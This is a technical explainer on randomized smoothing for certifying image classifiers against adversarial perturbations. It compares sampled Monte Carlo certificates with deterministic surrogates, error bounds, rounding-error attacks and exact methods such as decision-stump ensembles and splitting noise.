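# Replacing the sampled noise average in randomized smoothing with a deterministic approximation

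## What does randomized smoothing certify, and why does it need so many forward passes?

Randomized smoothing gives a classifier, most often a neural network that labels images, a provable guarantee against small adversarial changes to its input. The user adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the network on every noisy copy and takes the most frequent class. The frequency of that class determines a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. The guarantee holds for networks of any size and design, but a single certificate can take 100,000 forward passes (complete runs of the network from input to output). Several research groups have therefore looked for a deterministic approximation, a formula or a second network that computes the noise average, or something close to it, in one pass.

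An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that makes a network return a wrong label. A network may label a photograph correctly, then mislabel it after an attacker shifts the pixels by amounts too small to see. Researchers have proposed many training methods against such attacks, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. A certificate is a proof that covers every perturbation up to a stated size, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet. Size here means Euclidean (ℓ2) length, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change one pixel by its full range of 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8 steps each.

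### The smoothed classifier and its radius

The standard form of the method comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019). Lécuyer et al. and Li et al. had already proved guarantees for the same construction, but with smaller radii than the construction allows.

Start with any base classifier f, which maps an input x to a class. Choose a noise level σ, and let η be noise drawn from N(0, σ²I), meaning independent normal noise with standard deviation σ on every coordinate of the input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on the noisy input:

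g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Write p_A for the probability of that winning class. If p_A is above one half, then g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. At σ = 0.25, a class that wins on 99% of noisy copies has a certified radius of σΦ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 0.58. When the runner-up class's probability p_B is also known, a sharper formula is R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which reduces to σΦ⁻¹(p_A) when the runner-up takes all the remaining probability.

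The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still change its prediction under a tiny perturbation of the same image, so the deployed system must run g, with all its noisy copies, to get the protection.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, gave a short proof of the radius. For any function h with values between 0 and 1, let ĥ(x) be its Gaussian average around x. Their lemma is that Φ⁻¹(ĥ(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance (it is 1/σ-Lipschitz).

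To see why, suppose that the average at x is p and an attacker moves the input a distance r in some direction. This shifts the bell curve of the noise, giving more weight to points ahead and less to points behind. The average therefore falls fastest when h is 1 behind a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement and 0 beyond it. For the average at x to be p, the boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. After the move, the boundary is r closer, so the average drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). Applying Φ⁻¹ gives Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ, which is exactly r/σ less than before the move. For any other h with the same average at x, the fall is no larger.

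Let h be 1 where f returns the winning class and 0 elsewhere, so that its average over the noise at the original input is p_A. As the input moves, Φ⁻¹ of this average falls by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, so it stays positive at any distance less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). While it is positive, the winning class has more than half of the probability and no other class can overtake it, so the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

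The argument does not depend on the internal structure of f, so the method scales to large networks. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the sharper radius is the largest that can be certified from the class probabilities at x alone. For any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same probabilities has a smoothed version that changes its answer. The worst case is again a flat boundary. For a two-class linear classifier, the certified radius is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. A neural network has curved boundaries, so the true safe distance may be larger, but it cannot be determined from the class probabilities at x.

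Adding more noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. In 2019, on ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and the same smoothed classifier had an accuracy of 67% on unattacked images. At radius 3.0, the best choice was σ = 1.00, with a certified accuracy of 12% and an ordinary accuracy of 44%. They had to train f on noisy images to get these results, because noise this strong moves an image far from anything in an ordinary training set, and a network trained only on clean images may not label the noisy ones correctly.

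### Estimating the top-class probability

The formula depends on p_A, which nobody knows how to compute exactly for deep networks in general. p_A is an integral over all noisy versions of the input, and a 224-by-224-pixel color image has about 150,000 coordinates. The usual approach is to estimate p_A by Monte Carlo sampling.

Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure, CERTIFY, first draws a small sample of noisy copies, 100 in their experiments, and picks the class that f returns most often. It then draws a fresh and much larger sample, normally 100,000 copies, and counts how often f returns that class. The two samples have to be separate because the class was picked for its high count in the first sample, so that count is likely to overstate the probability that f returns it.

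The procedure uses the second count to compute a Clopper-Pearson lower bound on p_A. If k of n copies agree and the user tolerates a failure probability of α, the bound is the value of p at which k or more agreements out of n would have probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make that many agreements even less likely. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains. With α = 0.001, there is at most a one-in-a-thousand chance, over the random draws of noise, that it returns a radius within which g is not constant.

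The size of the sample matters even when the network is perfectly steady. Suppose that f returns the same class on all n copies. The Clopper-Pearson bound is then α^(1/n), since that is the p for which n agreements in a row have probability α. This caps the radius:

| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on p_A (α = 0.001) | Largest possible radius | The same at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99312 | 2.46σ | 0.62 |
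| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds less to the radius than the one before. By the same formula, a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies (Cohen and colleagues give a rougher 10⁵), and 5σ takes about 24 million. Published results show the cap. *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which introduces a training method that enlarges the certified radius directly, compares three ways of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. At σ = 0.25, all three had some certified accuracy at radius 0.75 and none at 1.00. At σ = 0.50, all three had none at radius 2.00, just past the cap of 1.91.

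Small samples also reduce the certified radius on less extreme inputs. When 99% of the copies agree, the procedure certifies a radius of about 2.29σ with 100,000 copies and about 1.98σ with 1,000. If p_A were known to be exactly 0.99, the radius would be 2.33σ.

On a single NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network, and 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with the 50-layer network ResNet-50. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *RRISE* that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at this rate would take more than 1,500 hours on one such card. Newer hardware shortens each pass but doesn't reduce the number of passes, and every input still needs a new set.

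Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far less computation. A companion procedure, PREDICT, takes a vote over noisy copies of the image and returns the winner if the margin passes a statistical test. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image but abstained on 12% of the images, against 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause abstentions by moving an image close to the edge of the certified ball, where the winning class may hold only slightly more than half of the probability. The proof guarantees that the smoothed classifier g still gives the same answer there, but the margin of a sampled vote will often be too small to pass the test. An exact average would remove this weakness and the computation spent on sampling.

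### Votes, probabilities and logits

So far each noisy copy has contributed one vote, but the network also gives every class a raw score, called a logit, in its last layer. The softmax function turns the logits into class probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1. One can average the votes, the logits or the probabilities over the noise, and the approximations of the Gaussian average differ in which of these they target.

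The same radius formula holds when the smoothed classifier averages softmax probabilities instead of counting votes. The lemma of Salman and colleagues covers any function with values between 0 and 1, and Zhai and colleagues used it to prove the radius for this case. But the certificate then applies to a different classifier. As Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification*, this classifier returns the class with the highest expected softmax score, which need not be the most likely prediction. Suppose that the network gives class A a probability of 0.55 and class B 0.45 on 60% of noisy copies, and gives A 0.05 and B 0.95 on the other 40%. A wins the vote 60 to 40, but B has the higher average probability, 0.65 to 0.35. Both answers can have valid certificates, each for its own smoothed classifier, but the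 radius for one classifier does not certify the other's label.

Sampling puts averaged softmax probabilities at a disadvantage to votes. Votes are yes-or-no counts, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. Softmax probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, so they need a more general bound, and Zhai and colleagues give two. Hoeffding's inequality subtracts √(−ln α / 2n) from the sample mean, regardless of the data. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, that is 0.0059, which caps the radius at about 2.52σ even if every copy gives a probability of 1. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance and raises the cap to about 3.57σ, still below the 3.81σ for votes. On all nine CIFAR-10 models that they certified both ways (with the Bernstein bound for probabilities), votes gave the larger radius. They therefore trained with averaged probabilities, which have useful gradients, and certified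 with votes. A method that obtained the average without sampling would avoid this disadvantage.

The lemma gives no radius for raw logits, because they have no fixed range. Suppose that the logit of some class is 0 on x's side of a flat boundary 4.75σ away and one million beyond it. Noise carries the input across that boundary about once in a million draws, so the average logit at x is about 1. Moving the input by σ towards the boundary raises the average to about 88. The average at x is therefore not enough to certify a radius. A certificate also needs something else, such as a proven limit on the size of the logits or on how fast they change. Even with such a limit, the usable radius may be small. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (2023) points out that class probabilities have much smaller Lipschitz constants than logits do, small enough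 to certify a meaningful radius.

### A second, looser radius

Another formula for the radius avoids Φ⁻¹. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, call it the L-bound, after the Lipschitz constant. If v₁ and v₂ are the largest and second-largest Gaussian averages at x, the top class cannot change within

R_L = σ√(π/2) (v₁ − v₂).

The reasoning resembles the earlier proof, with a cruder limit on the slope. The base network's output for one class minus its output for another always lies between −1 and 1. The Gaussian average of any function within those limits changes by at most √(2/π)/σ per unit of distance; this is an elementary calculation with the normal density, which Salman and colleagues carry out. Before the top two classes can swap places their gap must shrink to zero, and at that maximum speed it takes a distance of (v₁ − v₂) divided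 by √(2/π)/σ, which is R_L. (Salman and colleagues apply the same constant to each class separately and so arrive at half this radius.)

The factor √(π/2) is about 1.25 and the gap is at most 1, so the L-bound is at most about 1.25σ. The figures below assume that the runner-up holds all the remaining probability.

| Two largest averages | σΦ⁻¹(p_A) | L-bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.25σ | 0.25σ |
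| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.67σ | 0.63σ |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.28σ | 1.00σ |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.33σ | 1.23σ |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 3.09σ | 1.25σ |

The two radii agree near a tie and diverge where smoothing is strongest. Unlike CERTIFY, the L-bound uses the runner-up's probability. When the top class has probability 0.5 and the runner-up only 0.1, with the rest spread over many classes, CERTIFY's radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is zero, the L-bound gives 0.50σ, and the two-class formula gives 0.64σ. The two-class formula is never worse than the L-bound, so the L-bound is attractive mostly because it is simple. Its radius is a fixed multiple of the gap between the top two classes, so any error in a surrogate's averages changes the radius in proportion.

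### Three meanings of "deterministic"

Papers on replacing the sampled average often describe their method as deterministic, and the word covers at least three different claims.

The weakest claim is that prediction needs no sampling. Campbell and colleagues train a network whose ordinary output is meant to equal the Gaussian average of an earlier network, so predicting a class label takes one forward pass. They still ran CERTIFY with its noisy copies to get the radius, so certifying a CIFAR-10 image on a graphics card took almost as long as with ordinary randomized smoothing: 0.38 seconds compared with 0.41.

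Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that certification needs no sampling either. Their method, RRISE, returns a label and a radius from a single pass through a second network, which they train to predict the sampled average. Sampling happens earlier, to supply training targets and a set of calibration inputs. RRISE uses the calibration inputs to derive one safety margin, which it subtracts from every later probability. The certificate can still be wrong, as it can in CERTIFY, but the guarantees differ. CERTIFY's α bounds the chance of error for each input separately, however the input was chosen, because the only randomness is in the noise. The guarantee of RRISE holds on average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it may not hold for inputs an attacker chooses.

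The strongest kind of certificate has no probability of failure. This is possible for a linear classifier because the distance from a point to a flat boundary can be calculated directly. It is also possible with verification methods that work through a network layer by layer and enclose every output a perturbation could produce, although in 2019 none of them had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. A one-pass surrogate doesn't provide this guarantee just because it gives the same number every time. If that number differs from the true Gaussian average, the radius may be wrong on every run, and there is no failure probability α to report.

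## What must be true of an approximate average for its certificate to hold?

A surrogate is any network or formula that a system evaluates once in place of the sampled average. It can support a valid certificate without matching the Gaussian average exactly if its error has a proven bound and the certified radius is reduced to allow for that error. The size of the reduction and the inputs where the bound must hold depend on whether the certificate covers the smoothed classifier g, which the system no longer runs, or the surrogate, which now makes the predictions.

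### Certifying g and certifying the surrogate

Call the surrogate v, and suppose that at the input x its probability for every class is within ε of the true Gaussian average. Let A be v's top class at x, and q_A the probability that v gives it. The true average for A is then at least q_A − ε. If this is above one half, g also returns A at x, and it returns A everywhere closer to x than

R_g = σΦ⁻¹(q_A − ε).

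The proof uses v only once, at x, to get a lower bound on the top-class probability. The rest of the proof uses g, whose averages cannot change quickly. A bound on v's error at x is therefore enough for the certificate to hold, even if v is badly wrong everywhere else.

That is a problem if v is the classifier that answers. v is usually an ordinary neural network and may have adversarial examples of its own. If an attacker finds one inside the certified ball, the system returns the wrong class, yet the certificate is still true because g would have returned the right one. The RRISE certificate has this limitation. Park and colleagues prove that, up to the method's stated failure probability, a positive certified radius means that v and g agree at x and that g is constant in the ball around it, but they do not prove that v is constant there.

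A certificate for v needs the error bound at the attacked input as well. Take any point x′ at a distance r from x. Between the two points, Φ⁻¹ of the Gaussian average falls by at most r/σ, so the true average for A at x′ is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q_A − ε) − r/σ).

If this is above 1/2 + ε, then v still gives A a probability above 1/2, even if it underestimates the average by the full ε. The other classes share less than 1/2 − ε of the true probability, so v gives each of them less than 1/2 and returns A. Solving for r gives the radius within which v cannot change its answer:

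R_v = σ[Φ⁻¹(q_A − ε) − Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε)].

The error enters twice because v may overestimate the average at x and underestimate it at x′. Since x′ could be anywhere in the ball, the error bound has to hold throughout it. The radius is positive only if q_A is above 1/2 + 2ε.

Cohen and colleagues suggested a similar correction for sampled votes. Attackers can force abstentions near the edge of the certified ball, so they suggested certifying a smaller radius within which the winning class keeps some margin over the rest. R_v is such a radius, with just enough margin to cover the surrogate's error.

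A system that may abstain can do a little better. Suppose it answers only when v's top probability is above 1/2 + ε. If it returned another class B at x′, the true average for B would be above one half, so g would return B there too. But g returns A everywhere within R_g, so an attacker who stays within R_g can force an abstention but not a different answer. The error bound must still hold at x′, because with a large enough error there, the surrogate could give B a probability above 1/2 + ε.

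### What an error costs

The table gives both radii at σ = 0.25.

| q_A | ε | Radius for g | Radius for v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.169 | 0.169 |
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.155 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.411 | 0.411 |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.369 | 0.356 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.320 | 0.289 |
| 0.999 | 0 | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.573 | 0.566 |

Certifying v instead of g reduces the radius only slightly when ε is small. At q_A = 0.999 and ε = 0.01, the difference is 0.007. The hard part is proving that the error stays below ε throughout the ball.

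The same error shrinks the radius most for confident inputs. An error of 0.01 reduces the radius for v by about 8% at q_A = 0.75 and 27% at q_A = 0.999. The radius depends on how rare the other answers are, and lowering the probability from 0.999 to 0.989 makes them eleven times as common. In the formula, Φ⁻¹ is much steeper near 1 than near one half, so lowering the probability by 0.001 reduces the radius by about 0.0025σ near 0.5, 0.01σ at 0.95 and 0.21σ at 0.999.

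The error also caps the radius. With ε = 0.01, R_v is at most 2.30σ, even if v gives the top class a probability of 1. That is below the cap for CERTIFY with only 1,000 noisy copies. With 100,000 copies, CERTIFY's cap is 3.81σ, and a surrogate would need an ε of about 0.00007 to match it. An average accurate to one percentage point may be good enough to choose a label, but it is far too rough to certify the largest radii that sampling can.

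The other radius formulas need similar corrections. The lemma about Φ⁻¹, which *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) also proves, limits rises as well as falls. With the runner-up's probability q_B, it gives g a radius of (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q_A − ε) − Φ⁻¹(q_B + ε)], which can be positive even when q_A is below one half. The L-bound theorem of Campbell and colleagues has no error term because it assumes that v is exactly the Gaussian average. An error of up to ε reduces the gap v₁ − v₂ in their formula to v₁ − v₂ − 2ε for a certificate about g and v₁ − v₂ − 4ε for one about v. At high confidence, the L-bound is much less sensitive to this error. For averages of 0.999 and 0.001, an error of 0.01 reduces it only from 0.313 to 0.300, which is still far below the 0.566 in the table.

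In all of these formulas, ε has to measure the surrogate's distance from the average that the certificate is about. In the earlier example, a class had 60% of the votes and an average softmax probability of 0.35. A surrogate that output exactly 0.35 would have an error of 0 for the classifier that averages probabilities and 0.25 for the one that counts votes.

### Four kinds of error statement

Papers on one-pass surrogates describe the error in different ways, and the descriptions do not support the same certificates.

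| Kind of statement | What it says | What it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | The error is at most ε at every input in a region | Both g and v, for any ball inside the region |
| At a given input | The error is at most ε at x | g around x |
| On average over a data distribution | The error is small in the mean, or for most inputs drawn from the distribution | No particular input; at best, a share of inputs |
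| Asymptotic | The error tends to zero as some quantity, such as σ, tends to zero | Nothing, until someone bounds the error at the σ in use |

An asymptotic statement can be correct without bounding the error at a usable noise level. For instance, Campbell and colleagues base their training method partly on Bishop's 1995 result that training on noisy inputs is equivalent to training with a gradient penalty "up to higher order terms". Those terms may be tiny or very large, depending on the network.

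A one-dimensional example shows how much the approximation error can vary between functions. For small σ, the Gaussian average of a smooth function is approximately its value plus σ²/2 times its second derivative, with an error that shrinks like σ⁴. The class probability in this example is (1 + cos kx)/2, averaged at x = 0 with σ = 0.25. For k = 1, the approximation gives 0.9844 and the true average is 0.9846. For k = 10, the approximation gives −0.56, which is not a valid probability, and the true average is 0.52. The error shrinks like σ⁴ in both cases, so that rate does not guarantee a small error at a given σ. An attacker who can choose the input will look for places where the network behaves like the k = 10 function.

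A small average error over a data distribution is not enough, for a similar reason. A mean error of 0.01 allows an error of 0.5 on 2% of inputs. It also doesn't limit the error on inputs that never occur in the distribution, which include most adversarial images. An attacker can search for an image on which v is confident and wrong, following v's gradient if they have access to the network. Suppose they find one where v gives a class 0.99 and the true average is 0.40. At σ = 0.25, the uncorrected formula reports a radius of 0.58 for a class that has less than half of the votes. Subtracting a margin of 0.01 or 0.05 doesn't fix this, because the error is 0.59. RRISE's calibrated margin has the same limitation.

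The surrogate's errors at attacked images matter because a deployed system certifies whatever image arrives. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of how researchers present certified robustness, points out that this image may already be an adversarial example, and that adversarial examples can receive certificates too. Even with an exact average, if an attacker has moved an image far enough for g to misclassify it, g may also be constant around the new position. The system will then issue a true certificate for a wrong label. If the surrogate's error is small only on average, the certificate itself may be false.

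The Monte Carlo guarantee holds even at an attacked input, because the procedure draws fresh noise after x arrives. An attacker who knew the noise vectors in advance could search for an input on which they give a misleading count, and α would no longer bound the chance of failure. The guarantee also applies to only one run at a time. Someone who requests 1,000 certificates at α = 0.001 has up to a 63% chance of getting at least one false certificate.

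Sampling thus provides a bound at any single input, including an attacked one, so a sampled vote can replace g without a uniform bound over all inputs. A surrogate could do the same if it came with a proven error bound computed for each input it received. A bound computed only for the clean image would leave the system's answers to attacked images without a guarantee.

### Why measurement does not give a uniform bound

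A developer can check the quality of the approximation by comparing v with a heavily sampled average on test images. If the error is below 0.01 on all 10,000 test images, the same calculation as for noisy copies that all agree gives 99.9% confidence that at most 0.07% of images from the same distribution have an error of 0.01 or more. This does not bound the error at the worst point in the ball around any one of those images.

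Testing more points helps only if something limits how much the error can change between them. For a single class, the Gaussian average can change by at most 0.40/σ per unit of distance, or 1.6 at σ = 0.25, which is the limit behind the L-bound. If v obeys the same limit, which is a generous assumption, the error can change by at most 3.2 per unit. To keep it from rising by more than 0.01 between tested points, every point in the ball must then lie within about 0.003 of a tested point.

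A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates. Comparing volumes shows that a grid this fine over a ball of radius 0.25 would need more than 10^5,800 points. Even if every point in the ball only had to be within half the ball's radius of a tested point, the grid would need at least 2^3,072 points, or about 10^925. Each test would also need its own Monte Carlo run to estimate the true average.

The assumption about v is generous because deep networks rarely have a useful known limit on how fast their output changes with their input. One standard method bounds how much each layer can stretch its input and multiplies these bounds. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, put the resulting Lipschitz bound at roughly 10³⁰ to 10¹³⁰ for the deep residual networks typically used in randomized smoothing.

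Training on more data runs into a related obstacle. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) considers target functions that are ReLU networks, whose units pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. It proves that, under very general assumptions, the number of samples any training algorithm needs to guarantee a small error at every input grows exponentially with both the input dimension and the depth of the network. For example, a ReLU network can have a narrow spike between the samples, which none of them would reveal.

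The theorem does not rule out an accurate surrogate for a Gaussian average. Averaging over noise flattens narrow spikes, so the average is much smoother than the base network. The developer may also know the weights of f and so not have to rely on samples. But the grid calculation shows that testing is impractical in thousands of dimensions even for a smooth function. A uniform bound has to come from a proof that uses the structure of the network or of the approximation.

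### Rounding errors

The proofs so far also assume exact arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of binary digits, and round the result of each operation. These rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can invalidate a certificate.

Voráček and Hein demonstrate this with a one-dimensional classifier that checks whether subtracting a = 210/255 from its input and adding it back returns exactly the same number. It always would in exact arithmetic, but on a computer, rounding makes the last digits of the noisy input depend on the original input. The check succeeds essentially every time when the input is a plus noise, but only 46% of the time when it is 0 plus noise. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, standard smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a, and the usual Clopper-Pearson bound would give 1.9. Yet the smoothed classifier returns the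 other class at 0, which is only 0.82 from a.

The smoothing proof depends on an overlap between the noisy versions of nearby inputs, and rounding can almost eliminate it. Most noisy versions of a single pixel value could also have come from a neighboring value, but Voráček and Hein estimate that, for a typical CIFAR-10 image and a suitably chosen neighbor whose pixel values all differ by at most 2/255, the chance that this holds in every coordinate is at most about 2 in 10 million. They used this effect of rounding to construct a classifier with a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, split into two classes, although every image had an adversarial example within distance 1.

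These classifiers were built to fail, but on ordinary trained networks the researchers found no substantial difference between standard certificates and sound ones. They still consider the flaw worth repairing, because a dishonest company could exploit it to pass a robustness test.

Their repair uses the fact that image pixels take only 256 values. They place a rounding step in front of f, so that each noisy pixel also has a finite set of possible values. They compute the probability of each value to high precision and use random integers to draw the noisy pixel directly. Because the program never adds noise to a pixel, there is no sum whose last digits could reveal the original pixel. In the one-dimensional example, the repaired procedure certifies a radius of only 0.6, which is correct. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.0%, compared with 60.2% for the standard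 method.

If all images share one set of noise vectors, the time per CIFAR-10 image rises negligibly, from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. With new noise for each image, it rises to 31.70 seconds. Sharing noise is fine for a test set fixed in advance, but an attacker who learned the vectors could choose an input to exploit them, so a deployed system would need new noise for each image.

Certificates that involve no sampling have rounding problems too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers, whose certificates are mathematically exact. Their attack moves the input towards the boundary by almost exactly the certified radius, then tries many neighboring floating-point values in search of one that changes the label. It could never succeed in exact arithmetic. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the success rate leveled off at around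 50% when they computed the length of the perturbation with ordinary floating-point code, and was still about 5% when they used a rigorous upper bound on the length.

Subtracting a small constant from the radius does not solve the problem, because the rounding error depends on the data and the number of operations. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with an adversarial example more than 0.1 inside its computed radius. They propose rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the limits outward after every operation. The program then reports the lower limit of the radius. With this change, the success rate of their attack on the random linear classifiers fell to zero.

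A formula that integrates over the noise analytically never adds noise to the input, so it avoids the failure that Voráček and Hein found. But q_A and the radius are still computed in floating-point arithmetic, and a sound certificate has to include the rounding error in its bound.

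## When can the average be computed exactly?

For a few kinds of classifier, a formula or a short algorithm gives the noise average exactly, apart from rounding errors. The system can then run the smoothed classifier g itself, without having to account for approximation error. These classifiers all restrict how the noise on different coordinates can combine. Deep networks have no such restriction, and computing their averages exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

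### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, with one weight in w for each coordinate of the input, and picks the class by the sign of the score. Adding noise η to the input adds w·η to the score. A weighted sum of independent normal variables is itself normal, so w·η has mean 0 and standard deviation σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. However many coordinates the input has, the noise affects the answer only through this one number. The probability that the score keeps its sign is

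p_A = Φ(|w·x + b| / (σ‖w‖)).

In the radius formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), Φ⁻¹ undoes the Φ in p_A and σ cancels, which leaves R = |w·x + b|/‖w‖, the distance from x to the boundary. Cohen and colleagues also prove that smoothing never changes the answer of such a linear classifier, because the noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it.

Knowing p_A exactly does not always give the true safe distance. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example to show this. In one version with σ = 1, f returns −1 between −0.61 and 0.61, and +1 everywhere else. At x = 0, the noisy input lands outside this band 54% of the time, so g returns +1 with a certified radius of only 0.10. Moving x away from 0 makes landing in the band less likely, so g returns +1 everywhere.

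With three or more classes, even a linear classifier generally has no such simple formula. It predicts class A in a region with several flat sides, and the probability of class A is an integral with one dimension for each of the other classes. With ten classes, the integral has nine dimensions, far fewer than the 3,072 of a CIFAR-10 image.

### Decision-stump ensembles

A decision stump compares one feature of the input with a threshold and returns one of two numbers between 0 and 1. An ensemble averages the outputs of many stumps and, in a two-class problem, returns class 1 if the average is above 0.5. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) computes the exact distribution of this average under noise.

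The method first groups the stumps by the feature they test. The stumps that test one feature add up to a step function of that feature, flat between thresholds. The probability that the noisy feature lands on a given step is the difference between two values of Φ. Since the noise on each feature is independent, the group totals are independent too.

Adding these totals by brute force would be impossible. With 500 features and one stump on each, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ combinations of outputs. Horváth and colleagues therefore round every stump's outputs to a grid, typically with 100 steps between 0 and 1, when they build the model. The sum of 500 outputs can then take at most 50,001 values, and the algorithm needs to store only one probability for each. It adds one feature at a time:

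new P(t) = Σₐ p(a) · old P(t − a),

where P(t) is the probability that the running total is t, and p(a) is the probability that the next feature contributes a. This technique of reusing stored partial results is called dynamic programming.

Suppose each of three features contributes 80 steps with probability 0.9 and 20 steps otherwise. After two features, the total is 40, 100 or 160, with probabilities 0.01, 0.18 and 0.81. After the third, it is 60, 120, 180 or 240, with probabilities 0.001, 0.027, 0.243 and 0.729. The ensemble returns class 1 when the total is above 150, so p_A is 0.972 and the certified radius is 1.91σ. The eight combinations give only four distinct totals, and this reduction grows with each added feature.

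The certificate remains exact after rounding because the rounded ensemble is the model that makes the predictions. The table compares the certified accuracy with that of an earlier method by Wang et al., which bounds the worst-case effect of a perturbation without smoothing. Boosting here means adding stumps, or ensembles of them, to correct the examples that the current model cannot certify.

| Task | ℓ2 radius | Wang et al. | Stumps trained independently | Boosted stumps |
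|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer records | 0.7 | 60.6% | 75.2% | 82.5% |
| Images of two kinds of shoe | 0.4 | 51.5% | 81.2% | 84.5% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 0.8 | 63.4% | 91.6% | 96.3% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 0.8 | 23.0% | 89.6% | 89.6% |

Certifying all of the roughly 2,000 images of 2s and 6s took about 1.2 seconds with more than 500 stumps. On the 1s and 5s, the exact calculation gave an average certified radius 33.1% larger than sampling with 100,000 copies did, because a sample of that size caps the radius at 3.81σ and the exact calculation has no such cap.

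Besides computing p_A from the exact distribution, Horváth and colleagues fitted stumps directly to it. On the breast cancer data at σ = 1, these stumps had an average certified radius of 0.675, compared with 0.567 for stumps trained on sampled noise and 0.356 for stumps trained on clean data. They also certified records that mix numbers with categories, such as credit applications. For an attacker who may change one category, the algorithm finds the change that moves the ensemble's score the most, shifts the whole distribution by that amount, and computes the probability that remains on the correct side. On the credit data, 37.1% of cases, with both classes weighted equally, had a certificate against one changed category combined with a numerical perturbation of length 1.0.

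The method does not extend to arbitrary ensembles of decision trees, because a tree may test several features in sequence and trees that share a feature do not give independent outputs. The experiments covered only two-class problems, most of them easy.

### Splitting noise

*Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) changes the noise instead of restricting the classifier. Its certificates cover deep networks and have no failure probability, but the noise is not Gaussian and each certificate takes hundreds or thousands of forward passes. The certificates also measure a perturbation by its ℓ1 length, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels.

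Splitting noise draws a split point sᵢ for each pixel i uniformly between 0 and 2λ, where λ sets the noise level. In the simplest case, λ is at least 0.5. If sᵢ is below 1, it divides the pixel range from 0 to 1 into two intervals, and the midpoint of the interval that contains the pixel's value replaces that value. If sᵢ is 1 or more, the pixel becomes 0.5, which gives the base classifier no information about the original value.

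Now suppose that an attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ. Its noisy value changes only if the split point falls between the old value and the new one, which has probability |δᵢ|/2λ. The chance that any pixel at all has a different noisy value is at most the sum of these probabilities, ‖δ‖₁/2λ. Otherwise the base classifier receives exactly the same image as before. The average for each class therefore changes by at most 1/(2λ) per unit of ℓ1 distance, and the top class cannot change within an ℓ1 radius of

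R₁ = λ(v₁ − v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two largest averages.

The probabilities can be added this way whether or not the split points are independent. Levine and Feizi therefore draw only one random number and obtain every sᵢ by adding a fixed offset to it, wrapping around at 2λ. Image pixels have 256 levels, so all that matters is which two levels a split point falls between, and the shared number has only 2λ × 255 distinct values. Running the network once for each value gives the exact average. Independent split points would require (2λ × 255)^d runs for an image with d coordinates. The offsets can be public because the guarantee holds for any fixed choice.

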